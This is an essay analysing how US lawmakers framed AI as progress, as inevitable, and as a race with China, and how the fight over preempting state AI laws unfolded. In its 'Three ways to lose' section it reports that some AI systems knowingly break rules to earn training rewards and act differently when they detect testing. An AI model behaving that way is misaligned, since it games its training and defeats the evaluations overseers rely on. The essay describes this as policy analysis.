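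A speaker who argues that more capable systems will lead to better lives must assume that, as AI improves, the good people do with it will outweigh the harm, and that enough people will share in the good. That may well be true, but it is the main thing that supporters and opponents of faster AI development disagree about, and calling the development progress doesn't settle it.

Russell gave the subcommittee the largest estimate of the benefits. He said that building machines with general intelligence would have a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the entire American stock market, and complains that Russell didn't explain it. Russell had reached a similar figure in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) by supposing that AI would raise everyone on Earth to a comfortable standard of living. The estimate is therefore no evidence that the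 benefits will reach everyone, because it assumes that they will. Leach leaves out that Russell went straight on to Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect such machines to take control, so Russell wasn't trying to reassure anyone.

### From "one day" to the present tense

At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was building tools that "one day" could help people make discoveries and deal with problems like climate change and cancer. He added that its current systems couldn't do this. Ten weeks later, Blumenthal closed the second hearing by saying that "there are enormously productive uses" of AI, and gave curing cancer as his first example. Leach presents this as senators repeating a company's hopes without its qualifications.

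The change of tense affects how a rule looks. If AI might help to cure cancer one day, a senator can ask how likely that is and whether a safety test would delay it much. If AI is already curing cancer, any delay means more deaths, and the senator who proposes the test has to explain why patients should wait.

The transcripts only partly support Leach. Leach's quotation leaves out the end of the sentence, where Blumenthal calls these "potentially productive uses". Blumenthal had also just remarked, correctly, that the hearing had hardly discussed them. The witnesses had spent most of two hours on biological weapons, election fraud and loss of control. He had also raised the idea before Altman testified. In the official record of the first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he mentions "the promises of curing cancer" in his opening statement. He could have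 picked it up when he met Altman privately, or from almost any newspaper.

Leach shortens two other senators' remarks in the same way. She quotes Richard Durbin of Illinois calling AI's positive potential "enormous", but omits his next remark, that the danger was also profound. She quotes Cory Booker of New Jersey, who said that this was the best time in history to be alive "because of technology, innovation, and everything". Booker then said that the destructiveness of recent technologies really concerned him, and he spent the rest of his time on the power of large companies.

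Blumenthal did briefly talk about a hope as if it were a fact, but Leach goes too far when she writes that people at the hearings treated AI's benefits as categorically more important than its harms. Hawley opened by asking whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and later listed harms including lost jobs, lost privacy and damage to elections. At the first hearing, Altman testified that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released "vastly outweigh the risks", but Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, testified that nobody yet knew whether they would. Leach doesn't quote Marcus or anyone from the last hearing, where former employees of AI companies testified.

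There are only six hearings, so two people could test her claim better by going through every statement a senator made about AI's benefits and recording whether it was about the present or the future, whether it was hedged, and whether a warning followed.

### The tomato harvester

Leach's suspicion of talk about progress comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes a tomato-picking machine that University of California researchers had developed with public money. The machine cost so much that only large farms could use it profitably. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600, although the harvest increased. An estimated 32,000 jobs eventually disappeared. An organisation representing farmworkers sued the university, arguing that officials had spent taxes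 on a machine that helped a few private interests and hurt farmworkers, small farmers, consumers and rural California.

Many people regarded the tomato harvester's opponents as "antitechnology" or "antiprogress". Those words were partly accurate, because the farmworkers did object to a new technology. But their complaint was about who had paid for this machine and who had gained from it, and a person could make that complaint while welcoming most other machines. The harvester's defenders also had good arguments, since it picked tomatoes more cheaply and picking them by hand is exhausting. Someone who weighed all this might reasonably have decided that the machine did more good than harm. People who called the farmworkers antiprogress assumed that answer before comparing the cheaper tomatoes with the lost jobs.

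The general belief that technology improves lives is better supported than Leach allows. Booker asked when people would choose to be born if they didn't know what their race, sex or country would be, and answered "Right now." Life expectancy figures support his answer. Worldwide, life expectancy at birth has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 today, in large part because of vaccines, clean water and better farming.

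Booker also explained why this isn't an argument for leaving technology alone. Cars solved New York's problem with horse manure, he said, but they brought road deaths and pollution, and several federal agencies now regulate them. US road deaths per mile driven are less than a tenth of what they were in the early 1920s, because cars and roads have improved and governments made rules for both. History is good evidence that technology improves lives in societies that also regulate it, but much weaker evidence about what happens in societies that don't.

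Some of what the witnesses promised in 2023 has also come true. Altman talked about new discoveries, and AI has since proved major theorems. Proofs that nobody had found before are new knowledge, so they contradict Leach's statement that AI models only copy existing knowledge. The proofs haven't made life better for many people outside mathematics yet, and Altman's other example, cancer, still needs a cure.

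Leach uses loaded terms of her own. Calling enthusiastic claims "hype" implies that they are exaggerated, which assumes that the technology will fall short. Leach does argue for this, following the linguist Emily Bender, who says AI will never live up to what companies promise. But Bender's claim is a prediction, just like the companies' promises, and the theorems are evidence against it. The word "(Mis)understandings" in Leach's title suggests, before the reader has seen the senators' beliefs, that they were mistaken. Their belief that AI might bring large benefits looks more reasonable now than it did in 2023.

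### Genies and a gold rush

The evidence is stronger for Leach's claim that senators treated AI development as inevitable. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking AI labs to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. At the first hearing Hawley asked each witness about the letter.

Marcus had signed the letter, but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted an outside safety review before companies released products to 100 million people. Altman objected that nobody had said what should happen after the six months, and said companies should stop when a model failed a safety test rather than on a set date. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wasn't sure that a pause was practical. When Hawley asked her whether a pause would help people develop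 safety standards, she replied only that safety standards should have priority.

That exchange was at least partly about whether a pause was a good idea, but when Blumenthal and Booker joined in, they talked about whether it would happen. Blumenthal said that the world wouldn't wait and that adversaries were moving ahead, and he compared a halt to "sticking our head in the sand". That is an odd description of the people who signed the letter, who wanted a pause because they were paying attention to the danger. Booker said "There will be no pause," and gave the lack of a body to enforce one as a reason. Marcus agreed that a pause wasn't realistic.

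Booker was a member of Congress, which could create an enforcement body, and earlier in the hearing he had spoken in favour of a new agency. A senator who predicts that Congress will never impose a pause can help make it come true, because he is partly predicting his own vote and colleagues who believe him have less reason to try. He may still be right, because other countries might carry on regardless, but then he should argue that a pause would fail and explain why.

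Speakers at the hearings made the same prediction more vividly with metaphors. Booker told Marcus that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle", and Dally told the third hearing that the genie was already out. This is a fair description of some AI. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and Amodei explained that a company that lets people download a model can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. But the metaphor doesn't fit models that nobody has trained yet. Marcus immediately told Booker that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles".

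The genie metaphor depends on the premise that if nobody can recall the last system, nobody can control the next one. Dally came close to arguing for this when he said, according to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*, that no country or company could control a chokepoint in AI development. But Altman had told the subcommittee in May that only a few companies could afford to train the most capable models, and that the limited supply of chips gave the United States a way to set international standards. In July Amodei had also named chips as a bottleneck. Dally knew more about chips than either of them, but he worked for the company that sold them and stood to lose from controls on their sale.

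Leach notices a less obvious version of the same assumption in Altman's testimony. When a senator asked how OpenAI makes its models safe, Altman defended releasing them gradually, so that people have time to adapt. He contrasted this with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, which he thought would go badly. He was probably right about that, but he compared only ways of building and releasing the system, and took for granted that somebody would build it.

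In July Blumenthal said again that he didn't expect a pause, because the country was in a "gold rush" with no rules and few people to enforce any. Leach notes that two of the witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the letter. They could have told Blumenthal what they thought a pause would achieve, but he went on to ask about national security, and no other senator brought up a pause.

"Gold rush" describes the companies' behaviour quite well. They were spending heavily to get ahead of each other, with Russell putting the investment at about $10 billion a month. But if people are rushing because there are no rules, that is a reason to make some, and Blumenthal generally drew that conclusion. In Hendrix's (2024) transcript of the final hearing, he uses "gold rush" again, this time to argue that rules are urgent. He also says witnesses had assured him the horse "was not out of the barn".

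The hearing transcripts contradict Leach's conclusion that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI down or limit the companies' power. Altman asked for an agency that could license the most capable systems and revoke those licences. In the framework that Blumenthal's office described when the third hearing opened, he and Hawley proposed a licensing regime and an independent oversight body. A company that loses its licence has to stop, so Altman and Blumenthal both accepted that the government could halt one company's work for a stated reason, though they dismissed a temporary halt for every company. There may be good reasons to treat the two kinds of halt differently, such as the difficulty of getting China to agree, but the claim that nobody can stop AI can't be one of them.

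### An American way

Leach calls her third theme "AI nationalism". Chris Coons of Delaware worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens democracy and open markets. At the hearing on election deepfakes, Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against China's "state-driven" regulation and contrasted it with America's traditional "market-driven" approach. Leach also includes under this theme IBM's case for "precision regulation", which would cover particular uses of AI without hindering innovation.

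Gupta's contrast describes a real difference between the two governments. But a listener who accepts that light regulation is the American way may think of strict regulation as foreign, without asking which works better. American law includes plenty of strict regulation. Several participants at the first hearing wanted to model AI rules on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them, or on the licensing of nuclear power plants.

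The appeal to American values could also support the opposite policy. Leach quotes Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota on the "American way of putting things in place" and connects it with Gupta's hands-off approach. But in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Klobuchar asks for guardrails and complains that the United States has started to leave the rules to other countries.

Altman made a similar connection in 2023, when he told the subcommittee that American leadership was critical and also asked for a licensing agency. In May 2025, he testified at another Senate hearing, which Fortune (2025) reported was all about winning the race to dominate AI.

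## Race: the contest with China

In a race, everyone runs towards the same finishing line, one runner gets there first, and going faster is always better. People who say the United States and China are in an AI race are describing something real, since both governments want to lead in AI and each tries to hold the other back. But they also imply that their country should hurry.

In May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", which presupposes that there is a race. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the hearing along with a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the proposal warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

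### From a warning to a slogan

Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, had raised the subject more than eight years earlier. At a hearing in the autumn of 2016, he warned against "ceding leadership" in AI to "China, Russia and other foreign governments", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. The following year, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

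The race frame drew criticism almost as soon as it appeared. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written at Cambridge in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of a real race and of merely talking about one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that countries might become more likely to fight. They didn't deny the rivalry, since companies were already competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. But they thought people could describe the rush to build AI in ways that would encourage cooperation.

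Two articles from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made related objections. *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races rather than one between the United States and China, because AI is more like electricity than a weapon. *Killer Apps* (2019) quoted Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and argued that the idea of an AI arms race was mistaken and created dangers of its own.

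Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. After ChatGPT came out, some officials began to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as the best humans, might arrive soon and suddenly. They believed that the first country to build it would dominate the others for good, so the race now had an end point.

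In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. President Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but his administration kept describing AI development as a race. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, had "Winning the Race" on the cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out. The plan's first line said that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan called it "imperative" to win, and concluded that private companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape".

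In January 2026 Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, told a House subcommittee that talk of winning the AI race with China had become "commonplace". He used the phrase himself, but he worried that people repeated it without asking what the strategy was.

### What the companies wanted

The administration asked for comments before writing the plan. OpenAI's submission, from March 2025, mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal, according to Transformer. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, have government agencies use more AI, and loosen copyright limits on the material companies use to train models.

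The rivalry justifies some of these requests better than others. Companies need computing power to train better models, so if the country should stay ahead, it has a reason to build data centres. American companies might also fall behind if copyright law made them pay for books that Chinese companies use for free. That is a reason to let American companies have the books, but it doesn't show why authors should bear the cost. A government that thought the books vital to national security could pay for them itself.

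Google's submission, from the same month, is milder. It describes a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". A competition can go on indefinitely, as it does between shops, but "the outcome" still suggests that somebody will eventually win.

The Transformer article draws on a longer paper, *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They argue that technology companies invoked the race to get contracts, lighter regulation and other policies they wanted. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting technologies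 such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

This is good evidence that companies found the frame useful. It is weaker evidence that they "sold" it, the word used in the headline, because "sold" implies that Washington would not otherwise have believed in a race. Cruz was warning about China before most of these companies were lobbying on AI. The companies also wanted contradictory policies. Anthropic argued that the United States should keep advanced chips from China to stay ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.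 A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim rather than reject it.

The same caution applies to the critics. Hashim, who helped write the paper, edits Transformer. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funded research organisations that helped shape Biden's chip policy.

### Coal, solar power and a second race

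The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI on 25 June 2025. The hearing record, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), is subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by comparing AI to the space race and said he hoped the witnesses would explain how to stay ahead in "this defining race". Members of both parties then used the race to support policies they already favoured.

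Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably become the superpower of the century. He then defended tax credits for solar and other clean energy, arguing that AI needs electricity and solar plants are quick to build. At another hearing the following January, Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said that the United States was close to losing the AI race because China was building coal-fired power plants, and he called for more coal. If AI needs more power, the race is a reason to generate it, but not a reason to choose one fuel over another, and Torres and Barr would have disagreed about fuel even without China.

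Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, cited the AI race in January to attack the administration for letting China buy certain less advanced chips. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that "the competition itself is real" but that calling it a race is "incomplete", because politicians use the idea of a race to "unlock" other policies that need to be judged on their merits, such as overriding state laws and building infrastructure faster.

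Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the witnesses in June, tried to define the race and said there were two. In the race for commercial dominance, the United States and China are using AI as a new tool to compete for economic, military and political advantage. The other race is towards superintelligence, and he described it as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems no matter who built them. This improves on the idea of a single race because it allows for both countries losing. But a race against time is an odd way to describe a danger that people would create themselves, since humanity would have 20 more years to prepare if nobody built superintelligence in that time.

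Beall also openly defended loaded language. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, had accused the Chinese government of stealing American innovations and "weaponizing" them against American industry. Beall thanked her for choosing "weaponize" over "misuse", saying that strong language helps people understand the stakes. The word does that when there is a weapon, but Hinson was speaking partly about copying products to compete with American companies. That may be theft, and very damaging, without being an attack in the military sense.

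The exchange most relevant to policy began when Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that safety and speed were "conflicting values" and asked how much getting safety right might keep the country from winning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that there had been no trade-off so far. He said that seat belts and airbags had helped carmakers sell cars, and that safer AI would sell too. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, answered "Absolutely" when Johnson asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down.

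Clark's answer works for faults that customers notice, since a business won't pay for a model that invents figures in its accounts. It is less convincing for dangers to other people, such as help with a biological weapon, because a customer who never asks for such help has no commercial reason to pay for its removal. Governments had to require catalytic converters, which clean up a car's exhaust, for much the same reason. Clark told the committee that winning was necessary but not sufficient, and he asked for government testing of models. But by making victory the first of his two requirements, he did not allow for a case in which the country should give up some speed to get safety right.

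### What has to be true

The advice to hurry follows from the word "race" only if five things are true:

1. The United States and China are trying to reach the same goal.
2. There is a finishing line, so that people could tell when somebody had reached it.
3. Only one country can win.
4. The winner keeps the prize.
5. The best way to win is to go faster.

Torres's own example shows that one country can keep racing after the other has stopped. He said that the United States and Nazi Germany were in a race to build the atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so the Americans had good reason to fear a German bomb. But the German army had given up on building one by 1942, so for about half the war the United States was racing a country that had dropped out. Allied investigators found this out in late 1944. The United States finished first, and its monopoly lasted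 four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of stolen designs. It was reasonable for the Americans to start, since they couldn't have known in 1939 what Germany would do. But it would have been a mistake to assume for the rest of the war that Germany was still trying, without checking.

Calling the contest a race implies that both countries are pursuing the same goal. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the June hearing that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". Ten months later, at the committee's hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI but want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Chinese companies therefore concentrate on making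 models cheap to run, getting people to use them, and building them into robots and vehicles.

Public documents and spending support him. China's national AI+ strategy doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a state AGI project would probably require. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

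But Chan says that China's approach comes partly from necessity, because American export controls and a shortage of capital limit how much computing power its companies can get. A company that can't buy enough chips for the largest models will naturally work on efficient ones. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, as saying that money had never been the problem and that bans on advanced chips were. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba also say they want to build AGI. So China's behaviour shows that it isn't racing to AGI at full speed now, but it might if it had as many chips as the Americans.

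People who want to win the race disagree about where the finishing line is. Biden's advisers thought the race ended with AGI. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* draws a similar distinction between military and economic victory.

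How the race is defined affects what a government should do. Suppose Nvidia sells 100,000 advanced chips to a Chinese company. The sale helps America's rival if the race is to AGI, but it helps the United States if the race is for market share. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Two officials can both promise to win the race and still disagree about whether this sale helps.

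In most economic competition several countries gain, and a country that is second to develop electricity still benefits from it. The argument that the AI race will have a single, permanent winner depends on AI being different. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps in that argument. At some point AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so whoever has the best systems improves them fastest and a small lead grows. The leader uses this lead to develop weapons, or defences against weapons, that nobody else can match. It can then make its lead permanent by disarming its rivals or forcing them to stop their own AI programmes.

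If all this is right, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, and people who warn about falling behind aren't exaggerating. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the most persistent critics of the race frame, has written that AI could plausibly one day let a leader make its advantage permanent. But each step is uncertain. A lead in software may disappear if a spy copies the software. Factories and weapons take time to build, however clever the designer. The argument also assumes that the winners can control what they have built, since otherwise they would only be the first to lose control. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the point where people who expect dominance disagree with people who expect extinction.

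Beall told the committee that the United States' speed matters only relative to China's. The United States can therefore keep its lead by speeding up or by slowing China down, as the chip controls are supposed to do. It can also lose its lead while going as fast as it can. Mahnken called China a "fast follower" whose companies improve on other people's innovations, and American companies have accused Chinese ones of distillation, which means training models on the outputs of American models. If rivals are copying, a company that releases a better model sooner also gives them something better to copy. Better security might protect the lead more than releasing a model a month earlier would.

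### Giving up rules for speed

Abiri challenges the argument that the United States should loosen its rules on AI to win. He calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and defines it as the view that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He accepts security as the aim and asks whether deregulation serves it, not whether "arms race" is an apt metaphor.

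Abiri finds three assumptions. The durable lead assumption is that a country that gets ahead by deregulating will stay ahead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The low drag assumption is that rules hold companies back and that removing them would speed companies up by a useful amount. He disputes this mainly with evidence from environmental regulation. The net strategic benefit assumption is that a country with faster AI and fewer safeguards is safer overall. Abiri thinks such a country would be more exposed to cyberattacks and propaganda now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

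The gap between American and Chinese models' benchmark scores shrinks as both approach full marks, even if one side is still improving faster. A temporary lead can also be useful. If American companies have a model that can find security flaws six months before anyone else has one, they can use that time to repair the flaws.

Fast copying is also a problem for Abiri's side. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, rules that apply only to American companies won't keep them out of the world for long, because a less careful company elsewhere will soon offer them. Abiri can answer that American companies are usually first, so the rules would at least delay the spread, and that a country with no rules of its own is in a weak position to ask others for any. But his argument then gives stronger support to rules that China also adopts than to rules the United States adopts alone.

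Abiri chooses loaded words too. Calling the policy a "sacrifice" assumes that the rules are worth having. Some are, but dropping a rule that makes companies fill in forms nobody reads is no loss. He also writes that politicians and companies are trying to convince people that "recklessness is patriotism", though they would say they are weighing one danger against another.

### Three ways to lose

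Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing to AGI or superintelligence would bring three dangers: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether.

Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could make war more likely, partly because it is hard to measure. Governments can't assess a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win. AI would also speed up military decisions, leaving leaders less time to think. And a government that believed its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might attack first. There are objections to this argument. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so not start a war over it, and China and the United States both have nuclear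 weapons, which makes attacking either's data centres extremely dangerous. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge these objections but reply that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that the two countries might fight anyway over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Developers could lose control of an AI system because they can't be sure what goals they are training into it. Some current systems knowingly break rules to get the rewards their training offers, and some behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Developers who are afraid of coming second have less time to find such problems and a stronger motive to release a system before fixing them.

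The weakest part of the argument against racing is the danger of being overtaken. A country that stays out of a race can't win it, so a supporter of racing could treat the same danger as a reason to go faster. The danger counts against racing only if American racing makes China race when it otherwise wouldn't. Rendall and colleagues believe it does. They think China isn't yet bent on reaching superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into trying. Much of their case therefore depends on reading China's intentions correctly, as does their opponents' case.

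### What the word gets right

The United States and China would be rivals whatever anyone called it. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. Chan compares China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project, and says that its military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. China is also far ahead in building power stations, with more than 540 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025. The two countries compete for people as well. Krishnamoorthi said that 70 percent of America's AI researchers were born or educated abroad, and argued that the country was harming itself by deporting people it needed.

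A country can lose by ignoring a rival's advances in AI. If China's navy had much better AI for finding submarines, American submarines would be in more danger even if no Chinese official had ever used the word "race". Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for communications policy, told Roll Call that the Chinese state uses data to monitor citizens and networks to suppress dissent, and that countries that adopt Chinese technology may adopt some of these practices with it. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes a contest between systems that protect freedom and systems that stifle it, and expects computing power to decide the outcome. People can take these worries seriously without believing that the contest has a finishing line. Americans also have good reason to want their own government to lead, rather than one that jails its critics.

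Mahnken argued much of this case without the race metaphor. He asked the committee to think about the competition "for what it is: a competition", with poorly defined boundaries and no predictable course, in which the United States would have to sustain its advantage for a long time. This describes the facts better than "race" does. Yet he still advised hurrying, and worried that the country would tie itself "in knots" over risks. He supported that advice by guessing that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risks. The guess was wrong, since Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, works on AI safety, and some people in China have been arguing for safety rules.

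### "It is not a race"

The opposite slogan is now common. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), a paper for an Austrian research institute, is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One". *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, challenges the idea of a zero-sum arms race, in which one country's gain is the other's loss. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* predicts "No Winners, Many Losers". Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

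These phrases are loaded as well. "It is not a race" correctly describes the lack of an agreed finishing line, but it also suggests that there is no hurry. The unstated premise is that nothing very bad would happen if China got ahead, which may be true of AI in schools but false of AI in cyberwarfare. "Fiction" is stronger still, because it suggests something people can safely ignore, but Ó hÉigeartaigh himself doesn't think anyone should ignore the possibility of a lasting lead. His better argument is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, which anyone can check against what China is doing.

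More careful critics say which part of the race metaphor they reject. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, grants that the competition is real but questions whether it has a finishing line, offers a permanent advantage or requires maximum speed. Chan keeps the word "race" but makes it plural, testifying that China is running "several different AI races" and that the competition is "not a single contest". His version is accurate, but a listener who remembers only that there are several races to win may come away more worried.

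### Talking a race into existence

Critics also argue that calling AI a race helps to make it one. Contributors to the Cambridge anthology think the frame gets its power more from this effect than from its accuracy, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. As in past arms races, one government says it must win and speeds up. Its rival can't be sure the first government's intentions are defensive, so it speeds up too, which the first takes as proof that it was right.

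Something like this has happened with chips. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades and set out ambitious plans for one in 2014, but Chan testified that American restrictions, first under Trump and then under Biden, pushed the effort "into high gear". Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025, Chinese companies had 41 percent. Chan concludes that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the cycle of American controls and Chinese responses a "snowball effect".

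The Chinese government was responding to a ban on chips, not to the metaphor of a race. An American administration that talked only about "managing competition" could have imposed the same ban, and China would still have needed the chips. A critic who blames the word has to show that officials would have acted differently without it, or that the Chinese government reacted to the language itself.

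American talk of a race may have weakened the case for AI safety rules in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, and the speaker may have had reasons to blame Washington. It is still plausible, because an official who wants to slow down needs to be able to tell colleagues that the other side might slow down too.

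The damage from calling it a race isn't complete. In 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks about AI. China's latest five-year plan, published that March, promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI, which is too tentative for a government announcing a race. If later plans become more urgent, it will matter whether the Chinese officials who wanted to speed up cited American slogans or the chips China couldn't buy.

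## Innovation: the fight over state AI laws

The two main arguments for stopping American states from regulating AI were that the US was in a contest with China and that state laws would harm innovation. Hardly anyone will speak against innovation now that the word is no longer an insult, so a legislator whose bill is said to "threaten innovation" has to defend it before anyone has discussed what it requires.

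The dispute is about preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws with federal law. Congress usually preempts state rules by writing its own, but in 2025 House Republicans tried to override state AI rules without putting much in their place.

### From a ban to a floor

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restrict AI, though they could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, and he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed to cut the ban to five years. Blackburn then backed out, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

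Nicol Turner Lee, who directs a technology centre at the Brookings Institution, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that the ban's removal indicated broad support for letting states regulate AI (Turner Lee, 2025, *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*). The vote margin exaggerates that support, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clear he had lost.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were looking for another way to block the state laws. When that failed too, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs the Commerce Department to list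 "onerous" state laws, and makes states with such laws ineligible for part of their broadband money.

In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, and decide how their own agencies use AI, but they could not regulate AI development at all.

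In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and leading members of both parties attacked it. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as requiring audits and transparency reports from developers of frontier AI. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

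After the Democrats won the House, Trahan called on 19 November for "floor preemption", which would let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In eighteen months the main proposal in the House had gone from ten years without state rules to a federal minimum that states could exceed.

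State legislators kept introducing AI bills, more in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Colorado, however, weakened its rules. Its 2024 law was meant to stop AI from discriminating in decisions about things such as jobs and medical care. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law based mainly on giving people notice.

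### "Excessive", "onerous" and "undue"

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri). The warning is hard to dispute because "excessive" already means more than there should be, but people disagree about which rules are excessive.

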